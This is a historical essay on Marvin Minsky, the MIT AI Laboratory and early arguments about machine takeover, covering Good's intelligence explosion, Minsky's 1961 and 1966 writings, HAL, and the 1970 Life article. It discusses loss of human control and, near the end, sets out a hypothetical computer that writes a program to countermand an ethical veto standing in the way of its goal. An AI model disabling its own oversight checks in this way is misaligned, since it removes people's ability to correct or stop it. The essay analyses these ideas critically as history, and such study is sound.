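# Minsky and the MIT AI Laboratory on machines taking control, 1960s and 1970s

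## The MIT group and its machines around 1970

In November 1970 the American picture magazine *Life* quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI) research, as saying that if computers ever got control, people would be lucky if the machines kept them as pets. Darrach (1970) placed the remark near the end of *Meet Shaky, the First Electronic Person*, a long report on American AI research. People still quote it because Minsky ran one of the three main AI laboratories of the time, largely on Pentagon money, and he seems to be describing a machine takeover decades before most of his field took the idea seriously. People also dispute it because the words come from an excited journalist's report, not from anything Minsky wrote. The machines of 1970 could also do so little that a warning about their rule can seem far-sighted to some readers and silly to others.

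### People and money

Minsky trained as a mathematician, and as a graduate student he built an electronic machine that learned its way through mazes. John McCarthy, another mathematician, coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the mid-1950s. Both became assistant professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1950s and started an AI group there shortly afterwards, as Minsky recalled in *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition*, a 1983 preface to the group's early memos. Both wanted a machine with common sense. McCarthy tried to put everyday reasoning into formal logic, while Minsky preferred heuristics (rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing an answer) and ideas about how brains might work.

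McCarthy moved to Stanford in the early 1960s and set up a second laboratory. Soon afterward Seymour Papert, a South African mathematician who had spent five years in Geneva with the child psychologist Jean Piaget, arrived at MIT. He and Minsky ran the group together for about a decade. According to Minsky, they worked together so easily that either could make decisions without asking the other.

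The military funded the group from early on. Jerome Wiesner, who directed MIT's electronics research laboratory, gave the two founders their first money from a joint armed services grant. Around 1963, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who had once taught Minsky, went to Washington to fund computer research for the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). This led to Project MAC, MIT's large computing project, which absorbed the AI group. Minsky called the result "a golden age of financial support" and wrote that for a decade the group followed whatever scientific directions it thought best. It helped that Licklider's successors at ARPA, Ivan Sutherland and Larry Roberts, had recently been students in the same circle. Darrach's statement that the Pentagon was paying for most AI research therefore fits what Minsky wrote about MIT.

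In 1970 the group left Project MAC and became a separate AI Laboratory. The laboratory's name was already in use before then, so the job title attached to a quotation is not a reliable guide to its date. *The Greenblatt Chess Program*, by Greenblatt, Eastlake and Crocker, describes the state of their program in August 1967 and places their work at the "Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of Project MAC". The Harvard Crimson (1968), a student newspaper, introduced Minsky as head of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, but two years later Darrach still had him at Project MAC. Funding became harder to get in the early 1970s, when ARPA began trying to influence what the laboratory proposed to study. Minsky admitted that he and Papert could not deal with this, and they handed the directorship to their colleague Patrick Winston.

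### What the programs could do

Chess gives the clearest measure of how capable the group's machines were, because chess players have ratings. Richard Greenblatt, an MIT programmer and a good chess player, began the program Mac Hack in November 1966. Some MIT students had written an earlier chess program between 1959 and 1962, starting from McCarthy's research. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, Greenblatt looked at that program, decided he could do better, and added fifty heuristics based on his own knowledge of the game.

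In 1967 Mac Hack entered a tournament against people and scored half a point from five games. A chess-press report from the time, reproduced in Chess for All Ages (2017), gave it a provisional rating of 1239 and classed it as a beginner. It had found a couple of pretty combinations, but its play was erratic and its endgame very weak. It improved quickly. The Computer History Museum puts its rating at 1400, the level of a good high-school player. Kuck (1968) reported in *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program* that it had won a class D trophy at a Massachusetts amateur tournament, and called it the first program to play a creditable amateur tournament game.

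That was a real achievement. According to the Chess.com article *MacHack Attack*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had asserted that no program could beat even a ten-year-old. But the record is well short of *Life*'s 1970 claim that Mac Hack could outplay "some gifted amateurs" and would probably beat the masters within four or five years. No computer won a match against a reigning world champion until 1997.

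An earlier program had done even better at calculus. Minsky's student James Slagle wrote it around 1960 to do symbolic integration, the part of first-year calculus in which a student finds a formula whose derivative is given. Minsky described how it worked in an interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH around 1990. It had about a hundred rules. Some suggested a calculus step, such as a trigonometric substitution when 1 − x² appeared, and others did the high-school algebra. About a dozen checked whether a problem was getting too complicated, in which case the program dropped that approach and tried another. The program earned an A on an MIT exam, though Minsky added that it had mastered only formal integration and could not have passed the whole course.

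Programming a computer to see turned out to be much harder than programming it to do calculus. The group wanted a computer with a camera and a mechanical hand that could find toy blocks, pick them up and stack them. A block's outline changes each time it moves, shadows fall across it, and when two of its faces are equally bright, the edge between them disappears from the picture. Minsky told WGBH that one programmer's method would find three blocks out of ten and another's would find five, but not the same ones. He and Papert came to think the solution was a manager program that could select which of several mediocre vision programs to use in each situation. This is a respectable idea about minds, though it is also one people turn to when they have no vision program that works.

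Language was harder still. In 1964 another MIT student, Daniel Bobrow, began a program for algebra problems stated in words, such as those in which John is twice as old as Mary was. The difficulty was in the English, since the algebra was trivial. Shakey, the mobile robot of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), could understand about a hundred words of written English. The *Life* article took its title from the robot, spelling its name "Shaky". Darrach reported watching it push a ramp up to a platform, roll up and shove a block off, a task he thought would tax a lively four-year-old. Its computer held some 7 million bits, less than one megabyte. At MIT that autumn, Minsky and Papert had just begun a two-year effort to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to explain that Mary, who had a little lamb, had not had it for lunch.

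Minsky later called this pattern a "backwards regression", in which machines did the work of experts first and the work of small children last or not at all. He told WGBH that integration needed about a hundred rules, while a conversation with a small child might need a hundred thousand pieces of knowledge of many different sorts. He said this with twenty years of hindsight, but Papert's joke about the lamb suggests that both men had run into the problem by 1970. The pattern is a reason to doubt any forecast that infers general intelligence from a good result in chess or calculus.

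### Self-improvement and Good's argument

None of these programs could have taken control of anything. The worry was about what a later program might do once it could work on programs, including itself. The closest example in Darrach's article was at Stanford, where the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had grown tired of reprogramming their computer for every new chemistry problem and started teaching it to write such programs.

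AI researchers use "self-improvement" to mean that a program uses its problem-solving ability to make itself, or a successor, better at solving problems. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or switch off the machines they depend on. Either can happen without the other. A country might depend so heavily on quite unintelligent computers that it dared not turn them off, and a self-improving program might remain under human control.

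The British statistician I. J. Good put the two together in the form that later writers repeat. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which he had drafted in 1963, argued in three steps:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called this runaway growth an "intelligence explosion", and it would leave human intelligence far behind.
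3. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he did not show that each generation of machines would find the next improvement no harder, relative to its greater ability, than the last generation did, and the argument needs this to be true. A machine could be a better engineer than any human and still make slower and slower progress. Good did answer some weaker objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since people already have a cheaper way of making human brains. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, then for double the money they could probably build an ultraintelligent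 one.

The proviso in step 3 is also odd. It relies on the machine to supply the method for controlling it, which helps only if the machine is already cooperative. Good did not dwell on this. He advocated building such a machine, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. He did concede that it was "uncertain" whether its value would be positive or negative, and that the human race might become redundant. He ended by predicting that the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

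The mathematician Alan Turing said before Good did that machines might take over. In 1951 he expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and at some stage "to take control", as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments on the subject (Muehlhauser, 2012). Good had described the "explosion" by 1959. He wrote in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) that the outcome would be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

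Minsky very likely had the chance to learn of the argument by 1962. In *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of what its cover called partly-baked ideas, Good (1962) thanked him as one of three editorial consultants. The book included an early version of the argument in Good's own chapter on the social implications of AI, which Good later cited for the intelligence explosion. We can only guess whether Minsky read that chapter or took anything from it.

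### Published, reported and attributed words

The evidence for what Minsky and his colleagues thought about all this comes in three kinds, and they are worth very different amounts.

The best kind of source is text that a person published under his own name. In a 1966 Scientific American article, Minsky wrote about programs that improve themselves and asked whether people could keep "some sort of control" of the machines. The wording is his, and anyone can look it up. When a student used the passage in the Harvard Crimson two years later, he wrote that Minsky "said" this, as though in conversation. Only a comparison with the magazine shows that the student copied the words from print, and did so accurately.

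Even published text can be quoted misleadingly. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, a web collection of extracts from the 1965 paper on organism.earth, includes the sentence about the last invention but omits its condition that the machine be docile. Someone who reads only that extract gets a cheerful prediction without the control problem. Because the paper was published, a reader can at least find the rest of the sentence quickly.

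A reported quotation is one that a journalist or later author printed as someone's speech, with no text by the speaker to check it against. The pets line and Papert's line about the lamb are both reported quotations. The contents page of Life (1970) shows that Darrach's article appeared under his name on 20 November 1970, so the article is not a later invention. The page does not show that Minsky said the words quoted in the article. A recorded interview is somewhat safer because its transcript can be corrected against the recording. The WGBH transcript, for example, has Minsky suggesting "a logger rhythm" to calculus students, apparently a mishearing of "a logarithm".

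The weakest evidence is remarks and stories attributed to a person years later without a source. Minsky came across such a story about himself. He had put a beginner, Gerald Sussman, in charge of the struggling vision project for a summer, on the theory that everyone more experienced must be on the wrong track. By the time of the WGBH interview, he had seen Sussman described in print as a graduate student. Minsky said that Sussman was a freshman and that people had changed the story because they were too conservative to believe it. His correction is probably right, but it is also a recollection from more than twenty years later, and Minsky had warned readers of the laboratory's memos that his memory was "as treacherous as anyone's".

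## What Minsky published under his own name, 1961 to 1968

Minsky wrote about machines outgrowing people at least twice before the *Life* article, in a 1961 technical survey and a 1966 magazine article. The wording of both is well established, but both are mainly about other things, so it is hard to tell how far he committed himself. He gave a date in a 1967 textbook. He also advised on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film about a murderous computer.

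### The 1961 survey

By the early 1960s Minsky had collected enough ideas about intelligence to attempt a book. He recalled in *Unexpected problems with language machines*, part of an interview on Web of Stories, that he did not know enough to finish it, so he wrote a rather long paper instead. The paper appeared in January 1961 in the journal of the Institute of Radio Engineers.

Minsky began *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* with an imaginary visitor to our planet who hears two accounts of computers. In one, they are so brilliant that people must restrain them or be overwhelmed by their might, their persuasion or their revelation of truths "too terrible to be borne". In the other, they are slavish, literal-minded and dull. If the visitor went to look, he would find a few machines proving undistinguished theorems, occasionally beating their designers at games, or telling hand-printed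 letters apart. Minsky asked whether this was enough to justify "so much interest, let alone deep concern". He believed it was, because an era was beginning that would be "strongly influenced, and quite possibly dominated, by intelligent problem-solving machines".

In the next sentence he declined to guess what the future might bring. The rest of the paper, more than twenty pages, surveys search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. So the remark about domination is his reason for taking the subject seriously, and he never returned to it. Minsky also didn't make clear in the paper whether he meant that machines would rule people or only that they would dominate the era as railways dominated the nineteenth century. He accepted the words "deep concern" without telling his readers what to be concerned about.

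Minsky's closing remark was about people and computers working together. Time-sharing, which lets several people use one large computer at once, was just becoming practical. He expected the resulting "man-machine systems" to share in the advance toward artificial intelligence, and "perhaps for a time be dominant" in it.

A footnote comes closer to the problem of control than anything in the introduction. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer whose checkers program improved with play, had argued in a 1960 letter to *Science* that machines do not think, since a reliable computer does only what it is instructed to do. Minsky answered that a programmer can write the instructions without knowing what will follow from them. He might set up an evolutionary system "whose limitations are for him unclear and possibly incomprehensible", just as a mathematician does not know every consequence of his axioms.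 If that is right, a builder cannot promise that such a program will behave as intended, but Minsky used the point to argue that the programmer cannot claim all the credit when a machine does something clever.

### Programs that improve programs

Minsky also mentioned self-improvement in the 1961 paper, again in a footnote. He called it "bootstrapping" and described the idea as "old and familiar", but he thought a specific proposal for doing it, from Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon, might be new.

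Their program, the General Problem Solver, compared its current state with its goal and picked out a difference. It then looked in a table for a method that reduced that kind of difference, applied it, and compared again. To prove a formula in logic, for example, it might find that a symbol was on the wrong side and apply a rule for swapping sides. People had to supply the list of differences to look for. The proposal was to give the program the problem of finding a suitable list for itself.

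R. M. Friedberg had already tried having a machine write programs, with poor results. His simulated computer generated random programs of 64 instructions for very simple tasks, such as combining two bits. Whenever a program succeeded, the system made each instruction in it more likely to appear again. The machine learned to solve a few trivial problems, but it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. After a series of modifications, it was only a little worse than chance.

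Minsky gave two explanations. He called the first the mesa phenomenon. If a small change to a program usually makes no difference but occasionally makes an enormous one, the search is like wandering on flat-topped hills, with no slope to show which way is up. The second was credit assignment. An instruction is useful only as part of a group, so rewarding single instructions teaches the machine very little. Both explanations apply to any program that tries to improve programs, including itself.

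### The argument of 1966

By the mid-1960s, fear of clever computers was an ordinary magazine subject. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) told *Fortune* readers that if a computer ever surpassed human brainpower, its judgments would also be superior and it would finally have outwitted man. Two years later, Minsky addressed a similar public in "Artificial Intelligence" (pp. 246–260), an article in *Information* (1966), *Scientific American*'s September special issue on computing.

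Most of it describes programs. The most impressive, by the MIT doctoral student Thomas Evans, solved picture puzzles from intelligence tests, of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these five?" The program described the parts of each figure and the relations between them, such as a rectangle inside a triangle with a dot above both. It worked out what had changed between A and B, then looked for the same change between C and each of the five answers. If the match was imperfect, it removed details from its description of the change until the description fitted. It chose the answer that required removing the least detail. Evans's evidence suggested that the program scored at about the level of a tenth-grade pupil.

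Minsky used Evans's program to attack what he called a "common superstition", that a computer can solve a problem only if the programmer has specified every step. He and his colleagues understood the concepts Evans had written into the program, but they had no idea how well it would do compared with people until they tested it. Minsky had made the same point against Samuel, and he could now illustrate it with an example.

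On the last pages, Minsky turned to what people most often asked about, whether programs could learn from experience and improve themselves, and whether this was the obvious way to make them intelligent. "Both yes and no," he answered. Programs already reused methods that had worked and adjusted some of their own settings, but none could make an important change in its basic structure. Early experiments had relied too heavily on random trial and error. The attempt to get the General Problem Solver to improve its own way of describing problems rested on sounder ideas, but its makers had left it unfinished because they had trouble getting programs to communicate with each other. Minsky thought newer tools would probably be enough to complete it.

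Minsky argued that to improve itself substantially, a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems, and some ability to recognize an improvement when it found one. He saw "no inherent reason" why a machine could not have both. With a model of its own workings, it could treat self-improvement as one more problem to solve. He thought the programs of 1966 were "not quite smart enough" and could deal only with programs much simpler than themselves. But once people had built programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement, he wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin".

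At this point Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, a short reprint from 2016, replaces four sentences that matter to the argument with an ellipsis. In the first, Minsky predicted that as the machine improved itself and its model of itself, "consciousness", "intuition" and "intelligence" would begin to appear. In the second, he said that it was hard to say how close the threshold was, but that the world would not be the same afterwards. In the third, he granted that a reader might reasonably doubt that machines would ever be intelligent. In the fourth, the most important, he wrote that it was unreasonable to think that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop", or that people would always be able to compete with them "in wit or wisdom".

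Minsky mentions control only after this, in half a sentence: "Whether or not we could retain some sort of control of the machines," followed by "assuming that we would want to". The article contains nothing else about danger. In the main clause, Minsky says that the presence of "intellectually superior beings" would utterly change what people do and hope for, with or without human control, so he mentions control only to set it aside. The title "A Veiled Warning" is not Minsky's and came fifty years later. The cut makes it look more apt than it is by moving the half-sentence on control next to the runaway process.

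Readers could also take the passage as good news. Sense of Rebellion's *Human enhancement beyond the machine age*, an article for designers of everything from toys to cities, gives the sentence about the rapid evolutionary process as a reason for them to start using the new possibilities soon.

### What the machine would have to know about itself

The article does not explain what a program's model of itself would be, or why such a model should bring consciousness with it. Minsky had worked this out in 1961. If a creature can answer a question about an experiment without performing it, some part of the creature must behave enough like the outside world to yield the answer, and that part is its model. Because the creature's own actions affect the world, the model has to include the creature. When someone asks the creature why it did something, it consults this model and reports what it finds.

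Minsky argued that people keep one set of ideas for physical objects and another for minds because they have no good mechanical theory of the mind. He concluded that a robot with a similarly divided model would report that it had a mind and a body, and might be reluctant to believe that it was only a machine. On this view consciousness needs no special ingredient, so in 1966 he could expect it to arise as a by-product of better self-models.

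Minsky accepted that a machine cannot contain a complete model of itself. The model would have to contain a model of the model, and so on without end, so the nested models must lose detail and finally vanish. But he pointed to Turing's result that, with enough external space to write in, a general-purpose computer can answer any question about its own description that a larger machine could answer. A machine's size therefore does not by itself prevent it from studying itself. This is a sound reply to someone who thinks self-understanding is impossible, but it does not show that a machine could do it quickly. Minsky knew the difference, and elsewhere in the same paper he remarked that every well-defined problem is in one sense trivial, because a machine could try all the possibilities, but that this is useless in practice because chess alone has some 10¹²⁰ of them.

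### Would the process be rapid?

Minsky's argument improves on Good's from the year before in one respect, because it describes what a self-improving program would need. But like Good, he did not show that the improvements would continue, and he gave no argument for the word "rapid".

Minsky's threshold shows one way the process could stall. A program crosses it when it can improve a program as complicated as itself, but the improved program may well be more complicated, and so harder to understand and improve. Some improvements make a program simpler, though, and a good new idea can make up for a lot of added complication. Minsky gave no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

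The 1961 paper supports both sides. On the sceptical side, Minsky had insisted that the ability to tell which of two attempts is better, "however shrewd", cannot alone do better than trying everything, and that the searcher also needs some indication of where to look next. That weakens the second requirement of 1966, the ability to recognize an improvement, because recognizing one is of little use to a program that cannot find any. Friedberg's machine had this problem even though it could recognize success perfectly well. Testing also takes a lot of time. Playing whole games to learn one thing was too slow for Samuel's checkers program, so he had it compare its quick judgment of a position with the result of looking some moves ahead. It is harder to see an equivalent shortcut for a program that has just rewritten its way of thinking.

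The hopeful side rests on some arithmetic about planning. Take a problem that needs 20 steps, with 10 choices at each step. Blind search may need 10²⁰ trials. Now insert four intermediate goals, which divide the problem into five searches of four steps each:

5 × 10⁴ = 50,000 trials

This is a reduction by a factor of 2 × 10¹⁵. Minsky wrote that finding such intermediate goals would be worth an enormous effort, and that the gain would still be huge after a million failures.

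This suggests that a lot depends on the kind of improvement the machine finds. If it only makes itself a thousand times faster, it can search just three steps deeper in a problem like this one, because each further step multiplies the work by ten. Getting better at breaking problems into parts may take it past a barrier that extra speed could never overcome. Its improvement could fairly be called "rapid" if it kept making discoveries of this second kind, but would soon slow down if it only gained speed. In 1966 nobody had a program that could make such discoveries about itself, so nobody could tell how many there were to make.

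The claim that machines would not stop near the human level is much stronger, and it does not depend on a rapid process. Human intelligence is the level one species happened to reach through evolution, and there is no obvious reason it should limit machines built differently. Anyone who accepts that machines could come close to that level but denies that they could pass it should explain why. Speed still matters, because passing people in a month would leave far less time to correct mistakes than passing them over a century.

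### "Assuming that we would want to"

Minsky ended the article without recommending that anyone do anything, whether slowing the work down, studying how to control such machines, or even finding out how near the threshold was. Good had at least written about giving the machines suitable aims. Minsky did not discuss their aims, so his premises do not show that losing control of the machines would be bad.

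Part of the reason may be his purpose in the article. He opens with the question of whether a machine can be intelligent, and he argues with readers who think it cannot. For that purpose, "intellectually superior beings" make a strong ending, and safety advice would be a digression.

But "assuming that we would want to" suggests that he also doubted the premise, as though people might reasonably not want to keep control. Much later he spoke as if he did not want to himself. In an interview in the early 1990s, the journalist John Horgan objected that science done by machines would not be human science. According to Horgan, in *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)*, Minsky replied, "You're a racist, in other words," with no sign of irony. He called humans "dressed up chimpanzees" and wanted them to grow and create beings smarter than themselves, rather than remain in their "present stupid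 state".

The interview is evidence of Minsky's views in the 1990s, which may not have been his views in 1966. It is also reported speech, and a former associate had warned Horgan that Minsky liked to make outrageous remarks and advised him not to use one unless Minsky said it three times. Even so, the interview fits the aside in the article well, and makes it more likely that Minsky left out a recommendation because he was not sure there was anything to prevent, and less likely that he had a warning in mind but was too cautious to spell it out.

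### "Within a generation"

The next year Minsky published *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*, a textbook on the theory of what computers can and cannot do, which is the usual source for his best-known forecast. *Marvin Minsky*, an entry on Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects mistaken AI predictions, quotes the book as saying that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The entry gives no page number or surrounding text, so it is weak support for anything beyond those phrases. It takes a generation to be thirty years, which gives 1997, and counts the forecast as wrong because AI was then still a collection of narrow techniques. That seems fair, although "substantially solved" is vague enough that someone could still defend the forecast.

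The forecast looks bolder than his 1966 article, in which he had found it hard to say how close the threshold was. The two are compatible if he meant different things, since most of the problem of intelligence might be solved before any program could redesign itself. He also gave the same diagnosis in both. Asked in 1966 why programs were not more intelligent, Minsky had first pointed to shortages of people, time and computer capacity. Evans had stopped because his program no longer fitted into the computer's memory in one piece, and on Project MAC's new memory a puzzle that had taken minutes would take seconds. If such shortages are the main obstacle, thirty years is a long time in which to overcome them.

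Minsky called another obstacle "more serious." There had been only about thirty experiments of this quality, each program worked in one narrow area, and nobody could combine the programs because they represented things too differently to exchange results. This was a problem of ideas, and more memory would not solve it. The optimism of 1967 is therefore a little hard to reconcile with his own list of difficulties.

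The forecast and the article together make his silence about control more striking. If machines would be intelligent within a generation and could not be expected to stop at the human level, many of his readers could expect to live alongside machines more intelligent than themselves.

### Minsky, Kubrick and HAL

*2001: A Space Odyssey* opened in April 1968. In the film, HAL, the computer that runs the spaceship, turns on the crew. BBVA Foundation's *'2001' and artificial intelligence*, a page about a filmed interview with Minsky from 2014, names him as an adviser on the film. Stork (1998), in *HAL's Legacy*, a book comparing HAL with real computers, devotes a chapter to an interview with him. HAL's rebellion is not by itself evidence of what Minsky feared.

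His own account does not support this. In Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on "2001"*, he recalled that the director, Stanley Kubrick, would not tell him the plot, and that he knew little about HAL except that the film would have an intelligent machine in it. According to Stork, Kubrick asked him innumerable questions about what computers might be able to do 33 years later. Minsky remembered doubting that computers would understand very well what they were saying. He was recalling this decades afterwards and may have polished it, since he added that his doubt had turned out to be right. But it is plausible that he advised only on what computers could do and that other people decided what HAL would do to the astronauts.

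Arthur C. Clarke's novel uses Minsky's name, along with that of Good, who also advised on the film according to the Chessprogramming wiki. In the book, Minsky and Good discover in the 1980s how neural networks (simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells) can generate themselves according to any learning program. Engineers then grow artificial brains much as human brains develop. Nobody can know exactly how a given brain works, and even if they could, the details would be millions of times too complex for people to understand.

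One half of this, the incomprehensible brain, resembles something Minsky believed. His 1961 footnote describes a programmer who sets up an evolutionary system and cannot make out its limits. The other half, in which the fictional Minsky becomes famous for neural networks that start with little structure, is nearly the reverse of the real Minsky's published opinion. Although he had written his doctoral thesis on neural networks, by 1961 he expected that those starting with little structure would "never threaten to compete" in problem-solving with programs that people had deliberately designed. He thought they were worth studying as a source of components.

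## The argument in the Life article of November 1970

*Life* printed Minsky's remarks about machine control two and a half years after *2001* opened, in an article that was mostly about a robot. Darrach put the line about pets near the end of his text, after a long passage on how people might lose control of computers. *Life* also printed the line in large type on the same page, but left out everything before "If we're lucky". The habit of quoting the line without its argument therefore began in the magazine.

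### A machine that could read Shakespeare

Minsky's forecast comes early in the article, just after the account of Shakey. He told Darrach that in three to eight years (1973 to 1978) there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then begin to educate itself "with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that.

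This forecast is much bolder than what Minsky had published. In 1966 he had found it hard to say how close the threshold was, and in 1967 he had allowed a generation. The article doesn't explain what had changed, and much of it makes the forecast less plausible. His nursery-rhyme project with Papert was due to run until the autumn of 1972, so the early end of the forecast left about a year after that to get from "Mary had a little lamb" to Shakespeare. Darrach also reported that no program could browse through a book and learn from it as a person does, which would make it hard for a machine to educate itself at fantastic speed.

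The jump from average intelligence to genius is also a problem. "Educate itself" suggests study, and an average person does not become a genius by studying hard for a few months. Perhaps Minsky was counting on the machine's speed and memory. An average mind that never slept and read a thousand times faster than a person would know an enormous amount after a year, but it is less clear that it would have better ideas. If he meant that the machine would rewrite its own program, average intelligence is a low starting point, since the people who had written the best programs so far were far above average at programming and still found it hard.

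Shakey's history gives some idea of the real pace of progress. According to *1967*, a page about the robot on the website Cyberneticzoo, SRI's original proposal named 1970 to 1980 as the period for developing machines that could gather information in hostile surroundings. SRI photographed Shakey doing the block-and-ramp task in October 1969, and by the end of 1971 it had replaced nearly every part of the robot except the vehicle. SRI gave Shakey's last public demonstration in the summer of 1973 and then retired the robot, in the same year that Minsky's machine was supposed to become possible.

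### "Give us 15 years"

Darrach was suspicious enough of the forecast to ask other AI researchers about it. Many thought the timetable "somewhat wishful", and a common reply was "give us 15 years", which would have meant 1985. He did not name them or say how many he asked, but he wrote that they all expected such a machine eventually.

Herbert Simon had also picked 1985. American Heritage (2001) quotes him as promising that machines would by then be able to do any work a man can do. He had been optimistic since at least 1957, when he said in a talk quoted by Open Philanthropy (2016) that there were already machines in the world "that think, that learn, and that create". The researchers who corrected Minsky's dates seem to have shared his general outlook, so their agreement that the machine was coming adds little independent support.

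There was more doubt outside AI. Later in the article, Darrach wrote that many computer scientists considered talk of computer autonomy "a lot of cybernetic hoopla". He did not name them or give their reasons. He explained their doubt only by saying that most were hardware engineers preoccupied with the mechanical side of the machines. But people who knew what the hardware could do may have had good reasons for their opinion.

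He also mentioned experts who doubted that circuits would ever reproduce the finer processes of the human mind but still expected autonomous computers and an immense effect on society. This position deserved more space than it got, because the danger the article describes later comes from machines that make important decisions without supervision, which they could do without being able to tell jokes or enjoy Shakespeare.

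Darrach called a computer autonomous if it wrote its own programs and then used them, roughly as a person thinks up a project and carries it out. His example was the work of Lederberg and Feigenbaum at Stanford. After some initial success with chemistry, Lederberg was convinced that computers could learn to write programs in any field. Peter Ossorio, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, went further and told Darrach that computers have free will. He reasoned that any system that does one thing after another has more options than it can use, so it has to choose among them. By that standard a payroll computer has free will too, so the definition doesn't help in deciding which computers to worry about. Unlike Lederberg's work, it has no bearing on whether a computer can change the instructions people gave it, which is what matters for control.

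### The hopeful half

Minsky expected the effects to be good, up to a point. "The machine dehumanized man," Darrach quoted him as saying, "but it could rehumanize him." Darrach explained that if computers took over routine work and tedious low-grade thinking, billions of people could spend most of their time as they pleased. The other researchers he consulted thought an intelligent machine could also set off a third Industrial Revolution, end war and poverty, and compress centuries of progress in science, education and the arts.

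Simon was less sure that people would cope. He said that the Puritan work ethic might crumble too fast and that masses of people might succumb to "the diseases of leisure". Darrach then wrote that people's dependence on computers could be an even greater danger.

The hope and the danger have the same cause, though he did not say so. People who no longer do the routine work of an economy will gradually forget how to do it, so the more completely computers free people from work, the fewer will be able to take over if the computers have to stop.

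### The steps, and who speaks them

The table lists the steps in the article's argument from here to the pets line, in the order they appear. It separates words in quotation marks from Darrach's paraphrases and from what he wrote without crediting anyone.

| Step | Credited to | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, government and defence come to depend on computers | Partly to unnamed experts and scientists | Narration and paraphrase |
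| Nothing guarantees that machines will serve human interests unless people provide a guarantee | Minsky | Paraphrase |
| An autonomous computer could overrule its "ethical" instructions without malice | Nobody | Narration |
| Computers will design and build ever more intelligent computers | "The men at Project MAC" | Paraphrase |
| This spiral could get out of control | Minsky | Quotation |
| Future computers may be too complex to monitor | Nobody | Narration |
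| Switching them off would cripple the country and leave it open to the Russians | Minsky | Quotation |
| People must solve the control problem before computers run essential systems | Minsky and Papert | Paraphrase |
| A computer that put efficiency above ethics could destroy society or humanity | Nobody | Narration |
| Once in control, computers might keep people as pets | Minsky | Quotation |

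Minsky is quoted expressing a fear, answering an objection and describing the outcome, but the reason a computer would turn against its instructions is given in Darrach's own voice. It directly follows a paraphrase of Minsky, so Darrach may well have got it from him, but Darrach does not say so. *Life* confused matters further by printing the words about there being no question of "computer malice" as a large-type quotation, although they are narration in the text. Minsky later disputed what *Life* had printed, so even the passages in quotation marks in the text are not conclusive evidence of what he said.

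### Dependence and delegation

Darrach began by saying that if someone disconnected the computers then in use, many American industries, the telephone and power grids, the airlines, the mail, food distribution and the big government bureaucracies would be in immediate trouble and might break down completely. He thought Western Europe and the Soviet Union would suffer almost as badly, but he gave no source for either claim.

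He then wrote that doctors were already starting to rely on computers for diagnosis and for care after operations. AI experts expected that as economies became too complicated for planners, the planners would give computers nearly complete control of the national economy, and perhaps of the world economy. The Defense Department might have to let machines direct strategy and tactics to improve efficiency, cut costs and react faster. Diplomats would defer to computers that predicted Russian policy by simulating the whole Soviet state, including any computers in power there.

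These examples mix dependence on computers to keep a system running with dependence on them to make decisions. A telephone network may stop working without its computers, but the computers do not decide whom anyone calls. A country could rely on computers to run its systems without letting them decide what to do. Darrach gave no argument for moving from one kind of dependence to the other when he concluded that people were coming to depend on "thinking machines" for decisions about their survival.

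His remark about speed does supply an argument, though. A general who waits for human approval may lose to one who lets a computer respond at once. Each side then has a reason to hand over command even if both would prefer to keep it. The same pressure applies to companies competing on cost. This could happen with quite unintelligent machines, without anything like the forecast of 1973 coming true, so it is among the best-supported steps in the article.

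### Overruling the "ethical" instructions

According to Darrach's paraphrase, Minsky thought it would be hard to guarantee that machines would act in people's interests, because people had never managed to guarantee this for their own decisions. The difficulty is real, since anyone who wants to program a computer to serve human interests has to say what those interests are, and people disagree about that and often get it wrong. But the comparison could also be used to argue that machines should not have to meet a standard no government has met. The important difference is that people can often remove a bad government. If they could remove a bad computer just as easily, the lack of a guarantee would be much less alarming.

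Darrach considered a safeguard in which programmers would have a powerful computer test its important decisions for their value to human beings. He objected that an autonomous computer could "presumably" write another program to countermand the test. He attributed this to "computer creativity overcoming external restraints".

The word "presumably" marks an assumption, since a computer may be able to write such a program without having any reason to do so. Later in the article, Darrach suggests a reason when he imagines a computer that rates its own efficiency above its ethical obligation. Suppose people build a computer to make an economy grow, and add a separate test that vetoes any plan likely to harm people. A good problem-solver looks for ways around obstacles, and for this computer the veto is an obstacle. The plan that scores best on growth may start by disabling the veto, and the computer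 could arrive at that plan without any hostility toward people.

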